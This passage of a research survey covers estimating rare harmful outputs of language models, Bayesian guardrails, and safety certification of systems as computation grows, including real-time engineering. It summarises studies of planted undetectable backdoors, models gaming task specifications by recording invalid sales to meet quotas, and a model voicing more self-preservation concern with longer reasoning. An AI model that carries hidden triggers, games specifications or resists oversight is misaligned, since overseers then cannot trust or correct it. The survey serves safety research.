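*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the ranking of methods depends on how the comparison treats errors. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a designer wouldn't know. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages, much as six successive steps with a 10% chance each give one in a million. It did best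 or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic risks would probably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

These experiments concern single tokens, but Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study whole answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% produced at least one. The researchers estimate such probabilities by sampling from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often and reweighting the results, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They can estimate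 a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have about a 5% chance of containing even one harmful answer. But innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use small tests to predict what will happen when many more people use a model. For each test query, they measure the probability that it produces a given bad behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches. They find that it roughly follows

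−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

for constants c and k, which they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. If one query in 100 reaches a probability of 10^−8 and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−4, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then 10^−2 for one query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for one in 100,000. The test might contain no bad answers at all, yet a larger deployment would probably contain some.

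When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across a wider set of comparisons, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, and the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution. The method also works only if the test results contain some sign of the danger. If a model misbehaves only when it receives a particular password, the ten riskiest ordinary queries may give no sign of that misbehavior.

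### Reading the probability from the weights

ARC hopes to avoid this dependence on samples by calculating the probability from a network's weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues do this for networks with random weights and inputs from a known distribution. Their algorithm starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs, and sometimes more detailed statistics. It then approximates these statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, without running any input through the network.

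On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation was worse than guessing zero. Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a designer could in principle train a network to lower it, even if the dangerous event never occurred during training. In a small experiment, training on such estimates worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The method's guarantees don't cover trained networks, whose weights are far from random.

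*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, explains how ARC hopes to extend this to powerful AI systems. ARC would watch training, record structure as it appears in the weights, use that record to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the system until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The researcher acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand even one nontrivial case of turning structure into a better estimate. ARC also needs a way to handle real-world inputs and a mathematical definition of good behaviour.

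### Bounding harm without knowing the true theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail assigns probabilities to many theories of the world and updates them as data arrives. It bases its risk estimate on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, rather than on an average of the theories' predictions of harm.

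To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory the guardrail keeps

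Suppose four theories start out equally probable, and after some data their probabilities are 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. Under these theories, the probability that an action causes harm is 0.001, 0.001, 0.2 and 0.9, respectively. With α = 0.02, the guardrail drops only the last theory, so its bound is 0.2. The average prediction is about 0.03. A guardrail with a limit of 0.05 would block the action if it used the bound and allow it if it used the average. The bound holds with 90% confidence, since 0.02 is less than 0.1 × 0.25.

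This could establish that an action is safe without millions of trials, if it is safe under every plausible theory. But the guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, which it isn't in the nonrealizable case. Long lists also make the guardrail very cautious. If the list starts with 2^100 equally probable theories, 99% confidence requires α to be below about 8 × 10^−33, so one far-fetched theory with a tiny remaining probability can block an action.

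Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chose among ten options, where a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Even perfect knowledge of the risks didn't prevent explosions when the limit on the risk of each action was too loose. If each action has an independent 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

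The experiment had only about 1,000 theories, few enough for a computer to check every one. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to calculate the probabilities and find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly enough for realistic lists of theories. They suggest training neural networks to approximate both, but then the agent might learn to exploit the networks' errors.

### Hidden triggers

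Someone who supplies a model can make rare behaviour almost impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that a model can pass every efficient test of its behaviour and still contain a hidden trigger. For some training methods, an efficient tester can't detect the backdoor even by inspecting all the weights and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of result to testers with unlimited computing power.

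These theorems rule out a general method that can efficiently certify any model as free of triggers. They concern triggers that someone plants deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary training produces triggers.

A user may still be able to remove a trigger without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The paper's example is a program that adds numbers modulo n (it returns the remainder after division by n) but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, y − u, and then the sum of those two answers. Each request looks random, so a wrong answer planted at x + y has no special effect. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the user can make an error very unlikely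 by repeating the process and taking the majority result.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models that predict certain simple relationships, such as approximately linear ones. They make assumptions about the relationship being predicted but not about the model, which may be malicious. Nobody has shown that the tasks people give to language models have enough structure of this kind for these results to apply.

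Another defence is to detect the trigger when someone uses it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who sees one input at a time and must decide whether it is a trigger. The defender uses random examples of the model's behaviour to predict what the answer to this input should be, and raises an alarm if the model's answer differs. If the attacker changed few answers, the examples seldom include any of them, so a rarer trigger is easier to catch this way, although it is harder to find in advance.

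A defender with unlimited computing power errs with probability on the order of d · ε. ε is the share of inputs on which the attacker changed the answer, and d is the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the error probability is on the order of 0.1%. The proof requires the trigger to be a random input, because an attacker who could choose it could defeat any defender.

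Limited computing power changes the result. Christiano and colleagues give a fast defence for small decision trees with uniformly random inputs. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general programs of polynomial size, because an attacker can scramble the code enough to hide the change. This possibility is one reason ARC wants to watch training instead of analysing only the finished weights. A company that trains its own model could keep the necessary record of training, but a customer who receives only the weights would have to rely on the supplier for it.

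## Does behaviour change smoothly as hardware improves?

A company that has certified the best program for one machine will eventually want to run its system on a faster machine. The best program for the faster machine may score only slightly higher than the old program but behave quite differently.

### Three procedures at different speeds

Take the mail sorter's r1, r2 and r3 again (qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, running times 2, 5 and 7 seconds), with the same uniform deadline between 0 and 10 seconds, but let the machine run only one procedure per letter. If the original machine has speed 1, then on a machine of speed s, a procedure that used to take t seconds takes t/s, so its score is

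q · (1 − t/(10s))

or 0 if it needs more than 10 seconds.

| Speed | r1 | r2 | r3 | Best procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 | r1 |
| 0.7 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0 | r1 or r2 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.210 | r2 |
| 1.2 | 0.167 | 0.292 | 0.292 | r2 or r3 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.375 | 0.455 | r3 |

The best achievable score rises without a jump because it is the highest of the three procedures' scores, each of which changes gradually. But the best program changes entirely at speeds 0.7 and 1.2. If r2 is unsafe and the other two are safe, the bounded-optimal sorter is safe below speed 0.7, unsafe between 0.7 and 1.2, and safe again above 1.2. A designer who tested the best programs for speeds 0.5 and 2 would find no problem with either.

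The score can jump too if the deadline is fixed. With exactly 6 seconds available, the best score jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 at a speed of about 1.17, when r3 first finishes in time.

The best program changes as hardware gets faster because no procedure is best at every speed. *From Grind to Grasp* similarly observes that one chess engine may play better with little computation while another gains more from additional computation.

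Behaviour can change more smoothly if the machine may run two procedures in a row. The program that runs r1 and then r2 is among the best at every speed up to 1.2. Below speed 0.7, r2 finishes too late to affect the sorting. Above 0.7, the share of letters that the machine sorts by r2's reading grows gradually, reaching 30% at speed 1.

### A standard that allows for a faster machine

The looser standard that Russell and Subramanian use, asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO), ignores constant factors in hardware much as complexity theory ignores them in running time. Let kM be the machine M made k times as fast, or given k times as much memory. A program l is ABO in the average case if there is some k such that, for every rival program l′,

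V(l, kM, **E**) ≥ V(l′, M, **E**)

The worst-case version needs a measure n of how complex an environment is, such as the number of cities on a route. Let V\*(l, M, n, **E**) be the program's lowest score in any environment of complexity n. The program is ABO in the worst case if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival l′ and every n above n₀,

V\*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, **E**)

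Theorem 8 connects ABO to ordinary complexity theory. Suppose a program scores nothing for a wrong answer and more for a right answer the sooner it arrives. The worst-case ABO programs for such a task are exactly the algorithms whose worst-case running time on large inputs is at most a constant factor longer than any other algorithm's.

On the machine of speed 1, the highest score is 0.25. r2 achieves this score on that machine and r3 achieves it on a machine 9% faster, so both are ABO under the average-case standard. r1 is not, because it never scores above 0.2, however fast the machine is. The standard depends only on scores, so it does not distinguish the unsafe r2 from the safe r3.

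A universal program is ABO for any form of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian build one by chaining together the best programs for fixed deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. The same doubling makes a contract algorithm interruptible, though it can then take four times as long to reach the same quality. In the example, the chain runs nothing for the first deadline, r1 for the second and third, and r3 for the fourth. On a machine four times as fast, it has r1's answer after 0.5 seconds and r3's after 2.75. Programs on the original machine have no answer before 2 seconds and can't have r3's before 7, so the universal program's answer is at least as good as theirs at every moment. With the uniform deadline, the universal program scores 0.55 on the faster machine, where the best program scores 0.58. The best program on the original machine scores 0.25.

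If a signal announces the deadline, the universal program only has to stop when the signal arrives (Theorem 10). If utility instead falls with time in a known way, the designer must also supply a target quality at which to stop, because the program can't determine by itself how much a delay matters (Theorem 9). In a simulation of the mail sorter, the universal program on the faster machine was quicker and more accurate than the optimal programs on the original machine at every arrival rate tested.

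The universal program never runs r2, even though r2 is the best single procedure at speed 1. Skipping r2 is good if r2 is the unsafe procedure, but if r2 were the only safe one, the universal program would take every answer from an unsafe procedure and still satisfy Theorem 10.

Russell and Subramanian speculate that "ABO designs should be stable over reasonably wide variations in machine speed and size". They exclude machines so small that slight changes in them alter the best design significantly, and machines so powerful that they can compute perfectly rational decisions in time. The first exclusion comes close to assuming the conclusion, and a designer would need some independent way to tell whether a machine is large enough.

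A small calculation gives the conjecture some support. Suppose the designer can choose a network with any running time, and accuracy follows the curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed for their 40 networks. With the same uniform deadline, the best single network at speed 1 takes 2.3 seconds. On a machine 10% faster, the best network is one that would take 2.4 seconds at speed 1. The best design therefore changes gradually, although the networks' accuracy doesn't show whether two networks with similar running times make the same mistakes.

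The drift is smooth because each extra second of computing adds less accuracy than the one before. The newspaper company's savings didn't follow this pattern, so one more hour of computing changed its whole plan. Stability therefore depends on both how quality grows with computation and the size of the machine.

### Cooperation that depends on a short memory

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, extra memory can change how the players treat each other. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players betray in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning works backwards to the first round. Each player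 gets 100 points instead of the 300 they would have got by cooperating throughout.

Players with small memories can avoid this. Suppose each is an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states whose next state depends on its current one and on the other player's move. Both run a two-state program that cooperates until the other player betrays and betrays from then on. The only way to earn more than 300 against this program is to betray in the last round alone, which earns 99 × 3 + 4 = 301. An automaton that always sees cooperation can count rounds only by entering a new state in each one, so this plan takes 100 states. With 99 states, it can wait no later than round 99 to betray for the first time, which earns 98 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 299. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if both players are limited to 99 states, but not if either can use 100.

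Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that other cooperative equilibria exist even with much more memory. He restates the result in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. With the payoffs above, each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round, as *Computer Science and Game Theory* notes. For k = 2 and a million rounds, the range is 1,000 to a trillion states, if a million rounds is enough for the theorem to apply.

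An automaton with a trillion states could easily count to a million, but cooperation survives because the equilibrium pattern of play occupies its memory. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that such results usually rely on a pattern so complex that following it takes all of the machine's computing power, and objects that any noise makes the pattern collapse.

Neyman also proves that if the number of states is at least exponential in the number of rounds, the equilibria are those of players with unlimited memory, so both betray throughout. This does not require much memory, because b bits give 2^b states. A hundred bits are enough to record everything the other player does in 100 rounds, and an 8-megabyte computer could do this for about 67 million rounds, leaving aside room for the program. In games of ordinary length, real computers therefore have too much memory for the theorem to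 support cooperation. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that players with less memory will cooperate, because constant betrayal is an equilibrium for them too.

A smaller penalty for memory can have the opposite effect. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) studies a game that never ends, in which each state in a player's program lowers that player's average payoff by λ. The two-state program above no longer works, because neither player ever visits its punishment state and each can gain λ by dropping it. The players instead use programs that begin with betrayal as a kind of password. The simplest betrays once, cooperates as long as the other player responds correctly, and otherwise starts again.

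Two copies of this program soon cooperate forever, so each averages 3 − 2λ. A one-state player that always betrays gets 1 and 4 in alternate rounds against this program, and averages 2.5 − λ. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if λ is at most 0.5. Muhammad and Joseph's general formula implies that, with these payoffs, no pair of automata can sustain full cooperation if λ is above 0.5. If the players may also replace their automata during play, full cooperation is impossible for any positive λ, because each player would drop the password state once it was no longer needed. More memory thus ends cooperation in one game and makes it possible in another, and in both games the change happens at a threshold.

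### Language models with more parameters or more reasoning

Researchers have debated a similar question about language models. In 2022 researchers reported that some abilities, such as arithmetic with several digits, were missing in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Critics replied the next year that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose three models of increasing size get each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. Their chances of getting the whole answer right are 11%, 35% and 90%, but a test that gave credit for each digit would show steady progress. The reply is less reassuring about safety, because a dangerous ten-step task may do harm only if every step succeeds.

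Later studies measure models' behaviour rather than their accuracy. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, varied size within one model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, groups of four players could put tokens into a shared pot. Each token returned 0.4 to every player, so the contributor lost 0.6 but the group gained overall. People contribute less as such a game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. The models kept contributing even when Teo told them which round was the last. Contributions in the second half of the game fell slightly and gradually as model size increased.

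Successive generations of commercial models differ much more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. All 25 models scored similarly in coordination games, so testing that skill would not have revealed these differences in cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 of a ten-round game and never in round 10, as if it had taken only the first step of the backward argument. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

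These generations differ in training as well as in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of computation. The same problem affects comparisons between models that reason before answering and models that don't. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models from several developers cooperated less than their non-reasoning counterparts, and that groups with more reasoning models earned less overall. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found more free-riding among reasoning models in a game where players could punish one another. But *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that newer reasoning models ranged from steady cooperation to systematic betrayal in the last of 20 rounds.

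Changing the reasoning budget of a single model is a cleaner experiment, because the weights stay the same. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight tasks in which they could score well by doing something the user didn't want, such as recording an invalid sale to meet a quota. All six models they compared did this more often with high reasoning effort than with low, although the error bars overlapped for three. But the two Claude models in the study did it at least as often with no reasoning as with high reasoning, so their conduct improved with a little reasoning and got somewhat worse with more. The direction also depended on the task. With more reasoning, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

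Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found a more favourable trend. They asked models for advice in dilemmas where honesty would mean a loss, such as missing out on a raise by admitting that a colleague did the work. Models recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first, and in general more often the longer they reasoned. Rewording the question or sampling a new answer overturned dishonest advice much more often than honest advice. The study measured what the models recommended, which may differ from what they would do as agents. In other tests, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for self-preservation when it reasoned longer.

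A little reasoning can also hide a difference between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on versions of a 9-billion-parameter model, some of them fine-tuned on harmful material. In a version whose training material was 75% harmful, a measure of self-interested behaviour shifted by 21 percentage points when the model answered at once, but by 5 when it first reasoned for up to 256 tokens. Most of those reasoning runs reached the limit before the model had finished. The version with no harmful material gave aligned answers 84% of the time without reasoning and 97% with up to 4,096 tokens of it, so the gap may have narrowed partly because every version was nearing the top of the scale.

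These experiments show that behaviour depends on the amount of computation, and that more computation doesn't consistently make it better or worse. They can't show whether the change is sudden, because each tested only a few compute budgets. An average over many questions can also rise smoothly while the model's answer to each question flips at a different budget.

### Certifying again after an upgrade

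Faster hardware can change what a system does even if the program stays the same. Suppose the sorter runs r1 and then r2. At speed 0.6, r2 would finish after 11.7 seconds, later than any possible deadline, so the machine never acts on r2's reading and testing the whole system can't reveal that r2 is unsafe. At speed 0.8, the machine acts on r2's reading for one letter in eight.

The designer therefore has to check what each part of the old certificate assumes about the machine. A switch that cuts power to the rollers until a scan is complete works at any speed. If a proof depends on how long each step takes, the designer has to update it with the new running times. The designer has to redo any proof that no other program scores higher, because the faster machine can run programs that were previously too slow.

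For the sorter with single procedures, the designer can calculate where the best program changes. A procedure j of higher quality overtakes procedure i at the speed

(q_j · t_j − q_i · t_i) / (10 · (q_j − q_i))

provided that both can finish within 10 seconds. While a procedure scores above zero, its score is a straight line when plotted against 1/s, so with 40 procedures the best one changes at most 39 times. The designer can examine the best procedure for each interval between changes and be sure of having missed none.

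Nobody has such a formula for a language model, so the designer has to test it at each budget it will use, including no reasoning and reasoning cut off early. If supporting a limit of one disaster in a million takes three million disaster-free episodes at each budget, four budgets require 12 million. The designer must also repeat the same task many times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that the longer models reasoned, the more their errors varied from run to run rather than repeating. Natural differences in reasoning length affected this variation much more than the budget the researchers set, so a fixed budget doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour.

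The designer can avoid some of this work by excluding the same procedure at every speed. If the sorter may never run r2, its best single procedure changes only once, from r1 to r3 at speed 0.9. The exclusion also lowers the score most at that speed, by 0.067.

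## What do real-time engineers already guarantee?

The designer of the mail sorter took each procedure's running time as given. Engineers who write software for aircraft and cars often have to prove how long a particular program takes to run on a particular processor. They don't have to prove that the program is the best one for its machine, which makes their task much easier.

Real-time engineers need to know a program's worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest it can take on given hardware over all allowed inputs and hardware states. No method can bound the WCET of every program, because such a method would also determine whether any given program stops. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) explains that real-time programmers avoid this obstacle by limiting how often each loop can repeat and how deeply functions can call themselves.

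### The longest path through a loop

Suppose part of a braking controller averages ten sensor readings and uses a table to correct any invalid ones. The analysis first divides the compiled code into blocks that the processor always executes from beginning to end. The blocks and the possible jumps between them form a control-flow graph.

| Block | Task | Cycles per run | Runs on the longest path |
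|---|---|---|---|
| S | Set up | 5 | 1 |
| A | Check whether any readings remain | 2 | 11 |
| B | Add a valid reading | 4 | 0 |
| C | Correct an invalid reading and add it | 20 | 10 |
| D | Move to the next reading | 3 | 10 |
| E | Return the average | 4 | 1 |

The next step is to find the loop bound, which is 10 here. A tool can often find such a bound by tracking the range of values each variable may take. Otherwise the programmer has to supply it.

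The cycle counts come from a model of the processor that includes its cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and its pipeline, which lets it start one instruction before it has finished the last. The analysis works out which states the cache and pipeline could be in when execution reaches each block, and allows for every delay it can't rule out. In this example, block C takes 10 cycles if the correction table is in the cache and 20 if the processor has to fetch it from main memory.

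Finally, an integer program finds the longest path. If x_A is the number of times block A runs, and so on, the tool maximises

5x_S + 2x_A + 4x_B + 20x_C + 3x_D + 4x_E

subject to

- x_S = x_E = 1, because the program starts and ends once,
- x_A = x_S + x_D, because it reaches A from S or D,
- x_A = x_B + x_C + x_E, because it leaves A for B, C or E,
- x_D = x_B + x_C, because it reaches D from B or C, and
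- x_D ≤ 10, which is the loop bound.

The maximum is 5 + 22 + 200 + 30 + 4 = 261 cycles, when every reading is invalid. A quick method that might miss the longest path isn't enough, because its answer could be below the true WCET.

The bound may be too high because the longest path is impossible. *How to Compute Worst-Case Execution Time by Optimization Modulo Theory* (2014) gives the example of a path that requires x < 10 at one test and x > 20 at a later one, with x unchanged in between. If the engineer knows that at most three readings can be invalid, adding the constraint x_C ≤ 3 lowers the bound for the loop to 149 cycles.

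Knowing more about the cache can also lower the bound. Suppose the cache holds two blocks of memory, the table fills one block, and the program uses at most one other block between corrections. If the cache always discards the least recently used block, the processor has to fetch the table only once. The bound is then 171 cycles, even with ten invalid readings.

Many processors instead discard the block that has been in the cache longest, even if the program has just used it. *A Unified Framework for Quantitative Cache Analysis* (Kahlen and Reineke, 2025) gives an example in which a program uses one block five times and has to fetch it once under the first rule but three times under the second. Kahlen and Reineke prove that a two-block cache finds a given block at least half as often under the second rule as under the first. In the braking example, the cache finds the table nine times under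 the first rule, so it does so at least five times under the second, and the bound is 211 cycles.

### When a faster step makes the whole slower

On some processors, a delay at one step can shorten the whole run, so assuming the slowest outcome at every step is not always safe. Wilhelm and colleagues describe this on the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which guesses the outcome of a branch and fetches instructions in advance. A wrong guess fills part of the cache with useless instructions. If an earlier instruction is missing from the cache, the resulting delay can prevent the wrong guess, which would have taken longer to repair than the delay itself. An analysis that assumed the delay would therefore give too low a bound, so a safe analysis has to follow both the case where the instruction is in the cache and the case where it is missing.

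Engineers call this a timing anomaly, and it also occurs when several tasks share processors. Suppose processor 1 runs task A and later task D, while processor 2 runs B and C, starting whichever is ready first. B needs A's result and takes 4 ms. C's input arrives at 3 ms and C takes 2 ms. D needs C's result and takes 6 ms. If A takes 4 ms, C runs before B, and the last task, D, finishes at 11 ms. If A takes only 2 ms, B runs first and delays C until 6 ms, so D finishes at 14 ms.

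*A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) gives a strict definition of a system without timing anomalies. In such a system, an engineer only has to check the case in which every task takes its longest possible time, because no task can finish later in any other case.

### Measuring instead of proving

Wilhelm and colleagues report that most of industry estimated WCET by timing the program on test cases, which tends to underestimate it. Suppose the braking loop's true WCET is 171 cycles, but no test includes more than two invalid readings. The longest observed time is then 123 cycles. Adding a 20% safety margin raises the estimate to 148 cycles, which is still too low.

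A hybrid method measures each block separately and then calculates the longest path. This covers combinations of blocks that no test included, but the estimate is still too low if the tests missed a block's slowest case. For example, if the table was always in the cache when the engineer timed block C, the estimate is 161 cycles. A hybrid method doesn't need a detailed model of the processor, which can be hard to obtain. Rapita Systems, which sells a hybrid tool, reports that Airbus Defence & Space used it to help meet the aviation software standard DO-178B.

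Static analysis, the method that gave the 171-cycle bound, does not run the program. Reinhard Wilhelm, who led the development of one such tool, describes its history in *Real Time Spent on Real Time*. Airbus had found that its measurement method no longer worked for the processor it had chosen for the A380. On test programs from the older A340, the tool's bounds were about 15% above the longest observed times, roughly half the margin of Airbus's own method. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later accepted the tool for several time-critical systems on the A380 and other Airbus planes.

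The first usable version took about 14 person-years, and each new processor needed its own model. The analysis could predict only a quarter of the ColdFire's cache because the cache discarded blocks in an unusual way. A machine that is faster on average can be harder to prove guarantees about, and hardware designers can make analysis easier by giving up some speed. Wilhelm reports that one simplified pipeline was 6 to 7% slower on average but made the analysis about ten times as efficient.

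Probabilistic methods allow a very small chance that a program exceeds its time limit. *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2022) describes their use on hardware designed to have random timing. Suppose a program runs every 10 ms and may exceed its limit at most once in a billion hours on average. It runs 360,000 times an hour, so the probability per run must be below about 3 × 10^−15. No practical test could confirm this by counting failures. Engineers instead fit a statistical curve to the longest measured times and extrapolate, so the guarantee depends on whether the curve still holds far beyond the data.

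### From one program to a whole system

Several tasks usually share a processor, and a task can miss its deadline because others are using the processor. A schedulability test checks whether all the tasks will finish on time. *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (Liu and Layland, 1973) studies independent tasks that repeat at fixed intervals, each of which must finish before it is due to start again. The processor can interrupt any task for one with higher priority, and tasks that repeat more often have higher priority.

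A task's utilisation is its WCET divided by the interval at which it repeats. Liu and Layland proved that m tasks always meet their deadlines if their total utilisation is at most

m · (2^(1/m) − 1)

This bound is 0.828 for two tasks and 0.780 for three, and it approaches 0.693 as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a car's computer runs a braking task for 2 ms every 10 ms, a steering task for 5 ms every 20 ms, and a planning task for 15 ms every 50 ms. Their total utilisation is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.75, which is below 0.780, so they pass.

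The proof relies on the fact that a task waits longest when all higher-priority tasks become ready at the same moment it does. In that case, the planner finishes after 33 ms. If the planner took 20 ms, total utilisation would be 0.85 and the tasks would fail the test, but checking the worst case directly shows that the planner would still finish within 38 ms. Liu and Layland also proved that a processor can meet every deadline up to a utilisation of 1 if it always runs the task with the nearest deadline.

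These tests treat all deadlines as equally important. In a mixed-criticality system, some tasks need stronger evidence than others. Burns and Davis trace the standard approach to Vestal, who proposed in 2007 that one task could have several WCET estimates, with higher ones for stricter levels of assurance. A program on ordinary hardware has only one true WCET, but engineers can't know it for certain.

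For example, a flight-control task repeats every 20 ms. Ordinary analysis gives it a WCET of 8 ms, but the certifier requires the engineers to allow for 13 ms. A display task with higher priority runs for 2 ms every 5 ms. With the certifier's figure, total utilisation is 0.65 + 0.4 = 1.05, so the engineers can't guarantee that both tasks will meet their deadlines. They instead program the processor to drop the display task if the control task runs for more than 8 ms. By then at most 14 ms have passed, and the control task needs at most 5 ms more, so it finishes within 19 ms. Both tasks therefore always meet their deadlines if the 8 ms estimate is right, and the control task still meets its deadline if only the 13 ms estimate is right.

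Imprecise computation splits a task into a mandatory part and an optional part, which suits anytime algorithms. Liu, Lin and Natarajan use Newton's method for solving equations as an example in *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results*. Three steps from a starting guess of 1 give the square root of 2 to within about two millionths.

Suppose the car's planner needs 40 ms for its best plan but only 15 ms for an acceptable one. Running it for the full 40 ms would raise total utilisation to 1.25, more than the processor can supply. But the engineer can make the first 15 ms mandatory, so an acceptable plan is ready within 33 ms. The other two tasks leave the planner at least another 10 ms before the deadline to improve its plan. The schedulability test guarantees that the planner gets its 15 ms, but the engineer has to show separately that the plan it produces in that time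 is acceptable.

### A small controller that can take over

Engineers can also use a program they can't verify if a simpler, verified program can take over in time. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. A system runs a fast but unverified sorting program and checks that its output is in order. A verified component prevents the fast program from changing, adding or deleting items. If the output is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

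This arrangement needs WCET bounds for the check and the slow program. If the deadline is 100 ms, the check takes at most 2 ms, and the slow program takes at most 30 ms, then the fast program must finish within 68 ms. The system then always returns a correctly sorted list on time, whatever program or person does the fast sorting.

The Simplex design applies this idea to controllers for physical machines. The monitor usually can't tell whether a command is the right one, but it may be able to tell whether the machine could still recover afterwards. Let R be the set of states from which the verified controller can keep the machine safe. The monitor allows command u in state x only if

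f(x, u, w) is in R for every possible disturbance w

where f gives the state at the next check. Otherwise the verified controller takes over at once. The machine starts in R and can't leave it before the next check, so the verified controller always takes over from a state in which it can keep the machine safe.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the verified controller can brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/10, or 40 m. The unverified controller issues a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the 0.1 seconds until the next check. In that time the car would travel 2 m and reach 20.2 m/s, and it would then need 40.8 m to stop. The monitor should therefore allow the command only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 m away.

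To prove that braking works, let d be the distance to the obstacle. While the car brakes at 5 m/s², the quantity v²/10 − d stays constant. If it starts at or below zero, it stays there, so the car can't reach the obstacle while still moving. A function like this is called a barrier certificate. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, uses such functions to find R for more complicated systems.

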